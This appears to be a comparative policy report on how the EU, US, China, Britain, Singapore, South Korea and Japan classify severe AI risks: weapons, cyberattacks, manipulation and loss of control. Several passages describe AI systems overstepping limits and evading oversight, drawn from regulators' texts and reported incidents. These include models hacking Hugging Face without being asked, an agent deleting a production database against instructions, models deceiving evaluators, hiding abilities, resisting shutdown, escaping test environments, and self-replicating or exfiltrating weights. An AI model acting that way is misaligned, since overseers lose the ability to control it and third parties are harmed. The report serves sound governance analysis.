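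Suppose that 2 out of 100 untrained volunteers complete a hard laboratory task with a search engine, and 6 out of 100 complete it with an AI model. The success rate has tripled, but it has risen by only four percentage points. The Code does not specify whether such a result "significantly" lowers the barriers, and a developer could accurately cite either figure.

The baseline is just as open to interpretation. If the volunteers in the comparison group could use last year's AI model, each new model might add only a little, even while the total help available from AI grew quickly. California's SB 53 deals with part of this problem. It excludes information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", but only if the other source is not itself a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model). A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's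 chatbot would have given it too.

The meaning of "substantially similar" is less clear for material that a model has put together. If a model repeats a paragraph from a published paper, the exclusion applies. If it reads forty papers, resolves their contradictions and writes a single plan that suits the user's equipment, every fact may be public even though nobody has published the plan. The second case is more worrying, and the phrase "expert-level assistance" seems meant to cover it, but a developer could dispute that until a court decides.

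Companies currently fill in most of these details themselves. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies. The policies METR first studied, in 2024, all used capability thresholds, such as a model's potential to help develop biological weapons. SB 53 leaves the choice of threshold to the companies.

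### How much the evidence depends on the test

The studies that NIST relied on in 2024 found that language models gave minimal help with biological threats beyond what a search engine offers. Developers and governments have since become more worried. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices. In December 2025 AISI reported that the best models had overtaken PhD-level experts at solving problems in laboratory work. It also found that non-experts with a model were several times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable plan for one difficult procedure.

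According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, developers' model reports and the British and American testing institutes now treat a major AI-assisted chemical or biological attack as a credible concern.

Results from laboratory work have been weaker. In a study run in the summer of 2025 and published in February 2026, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices a series of biology tasks and let about half of them use language models. Few people in either group finished the core sequence of tasks, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Those with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, which might be chance or a modest real effect.

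These findings can all be true, because writing a plan and carrying it out are different skills, and novices fail in the lab for reasons that a written answer may not fix. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial doesn't establish an upper limit on what current models can do.

The models of 2025 were already a serious concern when judged by the information they provided or their capabilities. But under a strict uplift test that counted only completed laboratory work, a developer could have cited the Active Site trial and concluded that the risk was low. The law therefore needs to specify whether an inconclusive test counts for or against the developer. The EU Code comes closest, because signatories must leave a safety margin when they judge a risk acceptable, so being unable to rule out a risk is a reason to add safeguards. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material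 risk" and lets the developer decide how to treat an inconclusive test.

### Removing the data or testing the model

China and the EU recommend different remedies. TC260's main technical measure has been to keep weapons knowledge out of the model. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) summarises the first edition's rule as a ban on training with sensitive data from high-risk fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The 2025 edition repeated the advice. In 2024, TC260 also wanted providers to trace what people ultimately used their systems for, to prevent their use in making weapons of mass destruction.

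Under the EU's approach, a provider evaluates the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, adds safeguards if the risk is too high, and then evaluates again. According to CSET, providers repeat this until every risk they have identified is acceptable. Safeguards can include refusals, filters on questions and answers, or limits on who may use the model.

Excluding data from training has an advantage when a company publishes a model's weights, because users can remove refusals and filters but cannot easily add knowledge the model never had. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), a study by AISI and the research group EleutherAI, tested this by filtering text on dangerous biology out of the training data. The resulting models knew much less about the subject, did not easily learn it even with considerable further training, and lost little of their general ability.

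The study also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. TC260's 2025 warning is about this route, since a model that uses retrieval-augmented generation draws on documents that were not in its training data. Filtering only limits what a model learns in training, so it doesn't address the main risk in China's entry.

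A second difficulty is deciding what counts as sensitive. Removing instructions for making a nerve agent does not harm medicine, but a textbook chapter on how viruses infect cells is useful to both vaccine researchers and attackers. TC260's short rule does not distinguish between these cases.

The EU's cycle would catch the search-tool problem if the provider tested the model with the tools that users will have. But the cycle depends heavily on the quality of the tests and on limits that each provider sets for itself. A company that set its highest tier too high could complete every step and still release a dangerous model. The cycle is compatible with filtering the training data, which Samwald and colleagues list among the safeguards a provider might choose. A developer of open-weight models would benefit from using both.

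### A biological design model that slips through

Besides general chatbots, biologists use specialised models, trained on DNA or protein sequences, that predict how a molecule will behave or propose new ones. A well-known example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its partners released in February 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Anyone can download it. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, though no law required them to.

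Suppose another laboratory trains a model of the same size but includes those viruses. That model might help with vaccines, but it might also help a skilled person design a more dangerous pathogen.

The EU's systemic-risk duties would not apply to the DNA model, which is below 10^25 FLOP and, more fundamentally, is probably not a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the signs of a general-purpose model are training compute above 10^23 FLOP and an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A DNA model meets only the first criterion. The guidelines give a weather model as an example of one too narrow to count, regardless of its training compute. The Commission can designate models below the 10^25 threshold, but only if they are general-purpose. The tier for high-risk uses doesn't list biological design either.

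At the federal level in the United States, NIST warns in its CBRN entry that biological design tools may add design abilities beyond those of text-based models, and recommends assessing their potential for harm. President Biden's 2023 order had gone further by requiring companies to report to the government if they developed a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The laboratory's model would have been about 22 times over the biological threshold. That order is no longer in force, and the June 2026 order is about cyber capabilities.

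The model falls outside the laws of California and New York for three separate reasons: it is not designed for general use, it is far below their compute threshold, and a university laboratory has far less revenue than the threshold for the main duties. Lowering the compute threshold alone would therefore not bring the model under either law.

China's framework has no compute threshold, so TC260's advice to exclude sensitive data could apply as written. But the advice is not binding, and it fits this kind of model poorly because the laboratory wants the model to learn about viral genomes. In Britain, AISI could study the model as part of its work on dual-use science, but only if the laboratory cooperated voluntarily or the weights were public. A laboratory in Singapore could choose to use AI Verify.

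South Korea's duty for large systems starts at 10^26 FLOP. The Hiroshima commitments in Japan's guidelines apply to "the most advanced" foundation models and generative systems, which may or may not include a leading model in one narrow field. None of these AI rules would require anyone in the eight jurisdictions to test the model for weapons risks before publishing it.

This choice may be defensible. Specialised tools mostly help people who already know a lot of biology, and they are far fewer than novices with a chatbot. Many of the tools' developers are small academic groups that could not afford the EU's process. Someone who designed an organism would also still need a laboratory to make it.

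The argument has weakened since legislators drew these boundaries. A general AI agent can now run specialised software for its user, so a person may need less expertise to get useful results from a design tool. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting harm from a frontier model working with other software, as long as the frontier model "materially" contributed to it. The resulting duty falls on the company behind the agent, not on the maker of the design tool. Few makers have added safeguards voluntarily. The International AI Safety Report cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any.

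A better rule would probably start from a model's purpose and training data. The revoked American threshold did this in a simple way, but it would have covered some harmless models, since plenty of DNA has nothing to do with pathogens. A reporting duty for models trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses would be narrower.

### Grades and gaps

No jurisdiction is "absent" for CBRN weapons as a whole, although China's entry omits radiological weapons and the main British and South Korean texts omit both radiological and nuclear weapons. The lists differ in the weapons they name and even more in the test they apply. The US federal government, China, Britain, Singapore and Japan have entries for these weapons but impose no corresponding duty. South Korea imposes a duty, but its law does not tie that duty to weapons. Every jurisdiction with binding rules has a scope gap for specialised biological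 models.

| Risk | EU | US federal | US states | China | UK | Singapore | South Korea | Japan | Kinds of gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN weapons | Binding | Guided | Binding (New York from January 2027) | Guided (2025 text; provisional for 2026) | Guided | Guided | Named, plus a general duty | Guided | Uneven entry; entry without duty; scope gap for specialised biological models |

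## Do the lists agree on cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation?

The eight jurisdictions now probably cover cyberattacks more evenly than any other severe risk, although California and New York count only attacks that an AI model carries out without meaningful human oversight. They cover manipulation much less evenly. The EU lists it as one of four specified systemic risks, California's SB 53 does not mention it, and China's rules on public opinion have a purpose partly opposed to the EU's.

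The EU, the United States, China, Britain, Singapore, South Korea and Japan all acknowledged both risks when they signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and about AI amplifying disinformation.

### Whose cyberattack counts?

The cyber offence entry in the Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, covers the risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. As with weapons, the test is whether a model might significantly lower the barriers for attackers or significantly increase the damage they can do. The Code's examples include finding vulnerabilities automatically and writing programs to exploit them.

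NIST's information security entry begins with nearly the same risk, that AI makes it easier to find and exploit vulnerabilities. It then adds attacks on the AI system itself, such as theft of a model's weights. Under the Hiroshima Process commitments in Japan's business guidelines, developers of advanced systems should examine how their models could help find and exploit vulnerabilities. The wording is similar because the EU, the United States and Japan all took part in the Hiroshima Process, and the AI Act's recitals reuse its language.

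California's SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. New York's amended law has the same limit. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to break into a hospital network, approves every step, and causes 60 deaths. The EU's entry clearly covers this. Under SB 53 the harm is large enough, but the cyberattack clause probably does not apply because the gang was supervising the model. SB 53's weapons clause has no such condition and applies even if the model only gives expert-level help to a human.

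China's TC260 covers both situations, in separate entries of its 2026 framework. The entry on the spread of attack ability is about people who can now order a complex attack in ordinary language, or build autonomous cyberweapons and pass them on. The entry on self-directed attacks is about an agent that breaks the rules to complete a legitimate task and attacks another system without anyone asking it to. TC260 says such attacks could cause large incidents without warning.

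TC260's remaining cyber entry, on lagging defence, has no close counterpart in the other lists. Many defences recognise attacks by fixed rules or samples of earlier attacks, and TC260 warns that these could fail structurally against AI that adapts. It adds that uneven progress in AI could upset the balance of security in cyberspace. The EU Code also lists the balance between offence and defence, but only as one of many factors that may contribute to a risk.

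Evidence that AI systems could carry out cyberattacks on their own grew during 2026. At the start of the year, the International AI Safety Report had still concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. In July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By September, TC260 was citing tests in which advanced models had completed multi-step attack simulations on their own and broken out of test environments.

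The Hugging Face incident fits TC260's entry on self-directed attacks almost exactly. SB 53 also describes this type of conduct, but treats it as catastrophic only above a casualty or damage threshold. The EU's entry is harder to apply because its examples are mostly about malicious actors, and this incident involved none. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) identify a governance gap in Europe over autonomous cyber operations. The reporting rules in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) fit the incident better than the Code's risk entry does. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the breach seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

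The UK's voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI mainly addresses a different risk from the EU's cyber offence entry. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* explains that the work is mainly about risks to AI systems, not "the cyber security risks that stem from AI". A company could therefore follow the code and still sell a model that is excellent at hacking. Singapore's guidelines on securing AI systems have the same limitation. Better matches for the EU entry are the UK AI Security Institute's research on cyber misuse and, in Singapore, AI Verify's mention of offensive cyber capabilities as something to assess before deployment. South Korea's AI Basic Act has no cyberattack entry, only a general safety duty for the largest systems.

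### Is cyber the most evenly covered risk?

Recent government statements and policy suggest that officials see AI-powered cyberattacks as a pressing risk. The June 2026 US order covers models based on their cyber capability alone. In the same month, intelligence agencies warned in a joint statement that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

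*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), lists cyber escalation first among "the four risks nobody disputes". The others are help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and systems whose behaviour their operators cannot control.

Cyberattacks get the same coverage grades as CBRN weapons, but their coverage is somewhat more even. China's current framework has three detailed entries on cyberattacks, while its grade for CBRN weapons depends on last year's text. No jurisdiction leaves out part of the cyber category, whereas several leave out radiological weapons. However, the lists agree mostly on the name of the risk. The EU covers only large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and California covers only attacks that an unsupervised model carries out and that meet a casualty or damage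 threshold. The US government's threshold is classified.

### The cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer and designed to resist quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them, and are not publishing their methods.

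Three days earlier, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the federal bodies that lead on cybersecurity, had said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" but had called for faster upgrades. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) attributes part of the urgency to an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. Messages sent today could therefore be exposed later, even if nobody can yet exploit the weakness in their encryption.

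No one has used these findings in an attack, so they are a good test of what the cyber entries cover. Most of the entries cover a model's ability to make such discoveries. The EU Code refers to automated vulnerability discovery, and NIST and the Hiroshima commitments refer to it in similar words. A signatory with a model this good at breaking codes would have to assess it for cyber offence.

Reporting duties generally start with harm, so they may not cover the discovery itself. The Code defines a near miss as a case where a serious incident could have occurred but did not. A weakness found in time might qualify, but signatories only have to include data on near misses when they report a serious incident. Under SB 53, a mathematical result that researchers keep secret does not count as a cyberattack or a critical safety incident.

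General cybersecurity law does not fill the gap either. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws in their own products once attackers are exploiting them, and Chinese rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws in theirs within two days. Both place this duty on the product's maker, but an AI company that discovers a flaw in a piece of mathematics used in thousands of products may make none of them.

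| Jurisdiction | Closest entry | Does it cover the ability to find such weaknesses? | Must the company report the finding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Cyber offence | Yes, as automated vulnerability discovery | Not unless a serious incident follows |
| US federal | Information security; June 2026 order | Yes | No public duty |
| US states | Cyberattack without human oversight | Only if the model could also carry out the attack itself | No |
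| China | Spread of attack ability; lagging defence | Yes | Not under the framework |
| United Kingdom | Cyber misuse, as a research area | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Offensive cyber capabilities, as an example in AI Verify | Yes, in general terms | No |
| South Korea | None; general safety duty | Possibly | Only if the ministry treats it as a safety incident |
| Japan | Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes, as vulnerability discovery | No |

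The findings are dangerous because protection everyone relies on may stop working. TC260's entry on lagging defence comes closest to describing this danger, but it matches only in meaning, since its examples are about detecting attacks rather than encryption.

In practice the companies went to the US government, though it had no published rule requiring them to. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If these reports are correct, federal oversight of cyber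 risk is stricter than its "guided" grade suggests. But because the practice is secret, a company elsewhere that made the same discovery could not use it as guidance.

A broader reporting duty would have drawbacks. Cryptographers routinely look for weaknesses, and people trust systems that have survived these attempts. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two AI-assisted results: a significant weakening of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use. Requiring secrecy or government approval for such results would slow the work that makes cryptography safer. A narrower rule could require developers to confidentially report any weakness in already widely deployed cryptography. This would have covered December's findings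 but not July's.

### Manipulation in the EU

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned the sale and use of AI systems that rely on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if they distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act classifies systems intended to influence elections as high-risk.

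The ban and the Code cover different cases. The ban could apply to a small app that pressures lonely users into handing over their savings, whatever model it runs on. The Code's entry applies to a frontier model that could write personalised falsehoods for a million voters, even if nobody has used it that way yet.

### Why a match can hide opposed aims

China has binding rules in the same area. Its 2023 measures on generative AI prohibit content that incites subversion or undermines social stability, along with false and harmful information. They require a security assessment for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". TC260's first framework also warned of AI-driven "cognitive warfare". The 2026 edition adds emotional dependence and manipulation as a risk of robots that live or work closely with people.

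A crosswalk that compared only headings and grades would record the EU and China as agreeing, with a binding rule in each. A few cases show where they part:

| Case | EU's harmful manipulation entry | China's rules on public opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A foreign network uses thousands of invented people to spread false stories before a vote | Covered | Covered |
| A chatbot gives accurate information that persuades many people to join a peaceful protest | Not covered, because nobody distorts their beliefs | Probably covered, because the service can mobilise people |
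| A government agency uses a model to run fake citizens who praise its policies | Covered | Not the rules' target |

The EU aims to protect people's ability to form their own views, while China aims to protect public order and the state's authority over public debate. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), which European legislators sent to the Commission's head of technology policy while experts were drafting the Code, lists restricting freedom of information alongside election manipulation as a threat to Europe's democracy. A model altered to withhold facts about a protest could therefore satisfy a Chinese regulator but be seen as a threat to democracy in Europe.

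The two entries should therefore be recorded as overlapping, with a note about purpose. The AIR 2024 taxonomy handles this well by listing political persuasion, deterring democratic participation, disrupting social order and sowing division separately. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used the taxonomy to test 22 models of the time, and political persuasion was among the kinds of request they refused least often.

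### From NIST's entry to SB 53's silence

NIST's information integrity entry focuses instead on the quality of information. It covers content that blurs fact, opinion and fiction, or that could support large disinformation campaigns. The EU's entry would cover a campaign of true but carefully selected messages, each adjusted to one voter's fears, but NIST's might not. The future of NIST's entry is uncertain because the administration has told NIST to remove references to misinformation.

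SB 53 has no manipulation entry, and its thresholds would exclude most cases anyway. One argument for omitting it is that a manipulated election can do great damage without killing anyone, and that American laws restricting political speech often fail in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content on free-speech grounds. The omission is less defensible for manipulation aimed at a few powerful people, such as deceiving an official into ordering a military strike. Texas bans AI systems intended to encourage people to harm themselves or others or to commit crimes, but that rule covers only incitement to particular acts.

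Singapore and South Korea both ban deepfakes of candidates around elections. These bans have legal force, but they target particular fakes rather than a model's ability to persuade at scale, so they do not raise either country's grade. Singapore's generative-AI framework recommends labelling content with its origin. Japan's evaluation guide lists misinformation and manipulation as an area to evaluate. Britain's AISI studies how models influence people, and its general advice on safeguards against misuse is just enough for Britain to be graded "guided".

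GCSP's claim that nobody disputes the risk of mass persuasion is therefore too strong. Companies also disagree about it, since Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation alongside cyber misuse and Meta's framework leaves it out. Google's version covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes contexts, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. This is narrower than the Code's definition, which does not require the change to be systematic and substantial.

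### Measuring manipulation

Developers can test whether a model finds a software flaw, because the exploit either works or fails. Persuasion is harder to measure. If a model changes the vote of one user in 200, it changes 50,000 votes among ten million users. But in a trial with 1,000 people who use the model and 1,000 who do not, the expected difference is only half a percentage point, and chance could easily produce a difference of two points. A developer could therefore miss this effect and release a model able to decide a close election.

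Data on how people use models, and how the models behave in use, could support assessments of systemic risk. The AI Office discussed this on 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of its taskforce with the Code's signatories. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that such data could complement tests done before release. It would be especially useful for manipulation, which may develop over weeks of conversation with one user. But using it would mean examining what people discuss with a chatbot, including their politics, and a company would see the effects of manipulation only after the model had reached the public.

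| Risk | EU | US federal | US states | China | UK | Singapore | South Korea | Japan | Kinds of gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | Binding | Guided | Binding, for attacks without human oversight (New York from January 2027) | Guided | Guided | Guided | Named, plus a general duty | Guided | Uneven entry; entry without duty; scope gap for findings that are not attacks |
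| Large-scale manipulation | Binding | Guided (under revision) | Absent from frontier laws; narrow bans elsewhere | Binding, to protect public order | Guided | Guided, plus a ban on election deepfakes | Named, plus a general duty and a ban on election deepfakes | Guided | Missing entry; uneven entry; entry without duty |

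## Do the lists cover autonomy, self-replication and loss of control?

All eight jurisdictions have acknowledged that people could lose control of an advanced AI system, but their definitions range from the end of humanity to a coding tool that ignores an instruction. Only the EU, California and New York have specific legal duties on loss of control. Self-replication mostly appears as an example within another entry, and California's law leaves it out.

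### A capability, a narrower capability and an outcome

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to run its online shop for a month. An agent that can do this unaided has a good deal of autonomy. If it can also rent a second server and start a copy of itself there, it can self-replicate. The company might want it to do that in a busy week, so neither ability means that anyone has lost control. People can also lose control of a system that never copies itself. If a power grid depended on a single AI system that the operators could not safely turn off, they would have lost control of it even though it had never left its own machine.

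Official lists often combine autonomy, self-replication and loss of control. The research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts loss of control, an outcome, under "autonomous systems", a capability. The EU's Code of Practice instead lists loss of control as the risk, with autonomy and self-replication as possible sources of it.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code also separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. Its list of capabilities includes operating autonomously, planning over long periods, evading human oversight and self-replicating. Its list of propensities includes misalignment with human intent, "power-seeking" and harmful resistance to having goals changed. Another list covers the model's circumstances, such as its access to tools and the level of human oversight. A model able to copy itself might never try, or might try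 but have no connection to another computer, so testing for only one of the three can make a model seem safer or more dangerous than it is.

### How much control has to be lost?

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for an agreed definition of loss of control and did not find one. Other industries were no help, since in American road-safety documents the phrase can mean a skid. They therefore worked from scenarios and proposed three degrees:

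- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in economic damage. A 2011 US government assessment of national-level emergencies used a $1 billion threshold for cyberattacks on data, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation.

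A review of 130 works found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for their cost to be estimated. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, and the others include engineered pandemics, a war and infrastructure failures. The least costly would cost about $30 billion, roughly 20 times the upper limit for deviation. The loss-of-control scenarios that researchers describe in detail are therefore nearly all catastrophes.

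Many official definitions set a much lower threshold for loss of control. The EU Code refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues argue that this could cover systems already on sale, and give the example of a coding agent that deleted a company's production database after being told to change nothing. The agent was unreliable, but its owners could still turn it off. This case would not meet the International AI Safety Report's 2025 definition, which requires "no clear path to regaining control".

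Their reading of the Code is probably too broad. Signatories agree to resolve doubts about the listed risks using the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. One deleted database would not meet that test, but the fault that caused the deletion might if thousands of companies used the model.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, has the widest definition of loss of control. It includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, this covers harmless cases, such as a shop's customer service chatbot answering a question about income tax.

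| Text | What it takes to count | Lowest degree covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Deviation if read alone; closer to bounded when read with the Act |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Any of several departures from what designers or operators intended | Deviation |
| California's SB 53, catastrophic risk | The model evades control, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | Roughly bounded |
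| TC260's 2026 entry on model behaviour | The model breaks rules to finish a task | Deviation |
| TC260's 2025 entry on human control | AI seeks power and competes with humans for control | Strict, or close to it |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 edition | No clear path to regaining control | The upper end of bounded |

Apollo's scale can underrate self-replication because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. The scale is meant to measure the two separately, but a scenario cannot score high on one and low on the other. Suppose a model copied itself onto 10,000 poorly secured computers and then did very little. The damage might be a few million dollars, which the scale would class as a deviation, yet nobody could be sure of removing every copy. A scale that measured persistence by the effort needed to end the event would rank this case much higher. Stix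 and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and that their boundaries are not exact.

The three degrees are still useful for drafting rules. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, argues that each degree calls for different legal obligations. It says that confusing them leads people to overreact to small failures and prepare too little for serious ones. None of the official texts in the table specifies which degree it covers.

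### What each jurisdiction's texts cover

Three of the four entries in the EU's Code depend on whether the model "significantly" increases someone's ability to do harm. The loss-of-control entry has no such test, and one would make little sense because there may be no human attacker to help. The provider has to decide how much unreliability is too much. The Code suggests areas to examine, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and models that create or improve other models.

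The AI Act also addresses ordinary failures by requiring that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. This requirement depends on how people use the system, not on how capable it is.

NIST's generative-AI volume does not include loss of control among its twelve risks. Its "human-AI configuration" category covers people who trust a system too much, distrust it without reason or become emotionally attached to it. The public draft of April 2024 also included badly specified goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems under this heading, but the final version dropped both. NIST's general framework does advise organisations to define how humans will oversee a system, and to have a way to override or deactivate one that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. This advice is sensible, but it relies on the system not resisting.

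The White House Accord goes a little further, because its six signatories promise to monitor whether their models behave as intended during training and use. Together these texts justify a federal grade of "guided", even though NIST's list has no entry for the risk.

California's SB 53 is more specific. It lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the kinds of conduct that can amount to catastrophic risk, provided the harm reaches the law's threshold. Developers must also report two kinds of incident even when the harm is below that threshold. One is a loss of control that causes any death or bodily injury. The other is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

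SB 53's rule on deception is unusual because it can apply before anyone is hurt. Developers need not report deception that occurs only in tests designed to provoke it. Without this exception, companies would have a reason to stop testing. However, the first evidence of deception is likely to come from such a test, and the state might not learn of it. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so developers must decide whether an accident was a loss of control or an ordinary malfunction.

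Before its 2026 amendments, New York's act had broader wording. It would have counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if the episode showed an increased risk of critical harm.

The 2026 framework from China's TC260 has an entry on behaviour that departs from expectations. To finish a task, a model might break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It might also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 warns that as models become more autonomous, such behaviour will make them harder to control or interrupt, and safety evaluations harder to trust. Since 2025, companies and government testers have reported milder forms of this risk, in which models resisted shutdown, concealed abilities or left their test environments.

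The framework's fifth principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. Its only example of a risk is agents whose behaviour gets out of control. TC260 classes AI escaping human control separately, as a derivative risk.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes China's May 2026 guidelines on agents as more specific rules. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. Reuters writes that they "require" these steps, but they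 are implementation opinions, a type of policy document that normally directs officials and carries no penalties for companies. "Guided" is therefore the right grade, though it could rise, since a senior foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation.

For now, companies also have commercial reasons to follow the framework. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng argues in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that companies that follow it will earn more trust from customers.

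British law imposes no duty concerning any of the three risks. An October 2023 government paper on emerging safety processes recommended that developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and a lack of controllability. AISI studies how long models can work alone and whether they could undermine human oversight. It publishes much of this research, but developers don't have to act on it.

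Singapore's guidance is strongest on autonomy. Its framework for agentic AI tells organisations to limit an agent's access before deployment and to decide which actions need a person's approval. Apollo Research recommends much the same, arguing that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities is too immature to base regulation on, whereas anyone can already decide what a system may access. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda, refers to a more extreme case, in which advanced systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it.

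South Korea requires people to stay in charge of high-impact AI, which puts a binding limit on how much autonomy those systems can have. The general safety duty for the largest models does not mention loss of control. The clearest Korean text on this risk is again the Seoul statement, in which ministers recognised severe risks from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight".

Under the Hiroshima Process commitments in Japan's guidelines, developers should also examine whether a model could control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure, and whether it could copy itself. Both abilities could lead to a loss of control, so the label "guided" is fair, although the commitments list them as separate risks rather than as parts of a larger one.

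### Where the word "self-replication" appears

Self-replication is easy to overlook when comparing taxonomies because one document can list it as a risk to assess, another as a capability to test, and another as an example of how some other risk could arise.

| Jurisdiction | Where it appears | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Recitals of the AI Act | Example of a risk that international bodies have identified |
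| EU | Code of Practice, loss-of-control entry | Example of a source of that risk |
| EU | Code of Practice, list of capabilities | Capability to consider when looking for risks |
| US federal | Not in NIST's twelve risks; in the Seoul statement | Example of evading oversight |
| US states | Not in SB 53 | None |
| China | TC260's frameworks of 2024 and 2025 | One step in a scenario about AI escaping control |
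| United Kingdom | Seoul statement; AISI's research | Example; capability to test |
| Singapore | Seoul statement | Example of evading oversight |
| South Korea | Seoul statement | Example of evading oversight |
| Japan | Hiroshima Process commitments in the business guidelines; Seoul statement | Risk to assess; example of evading oversight |

Among the national documents compared here, only Japan's voluntary guidelines list self-replication as a separate risk for developers to examine. The wording comes from the G7. Britain and the United States are also members, but neither has included it in its own guidance for developers.

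The Code of Practice uses a related term, "(self-)exfiltration", for when a model's weights leave secure storage, whether an outsider takes them or the model moves them itself. The European Commission lists this among insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. A serious case would fall under the Code's reporting rule for cybersecurity breaches. SB 53 also requires stolen or leaked weights to be reported, but only if the theft or leak kills or injures someone.

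Exfiltration differs from self-replication. A model that has moved its weights to an outside server has replicated only once that copy is running. A model with openly published weights can replicate without exfiltration, since it can download them as anyone else can. Rules about protecting weights therefore cover self-replication only for closed models.

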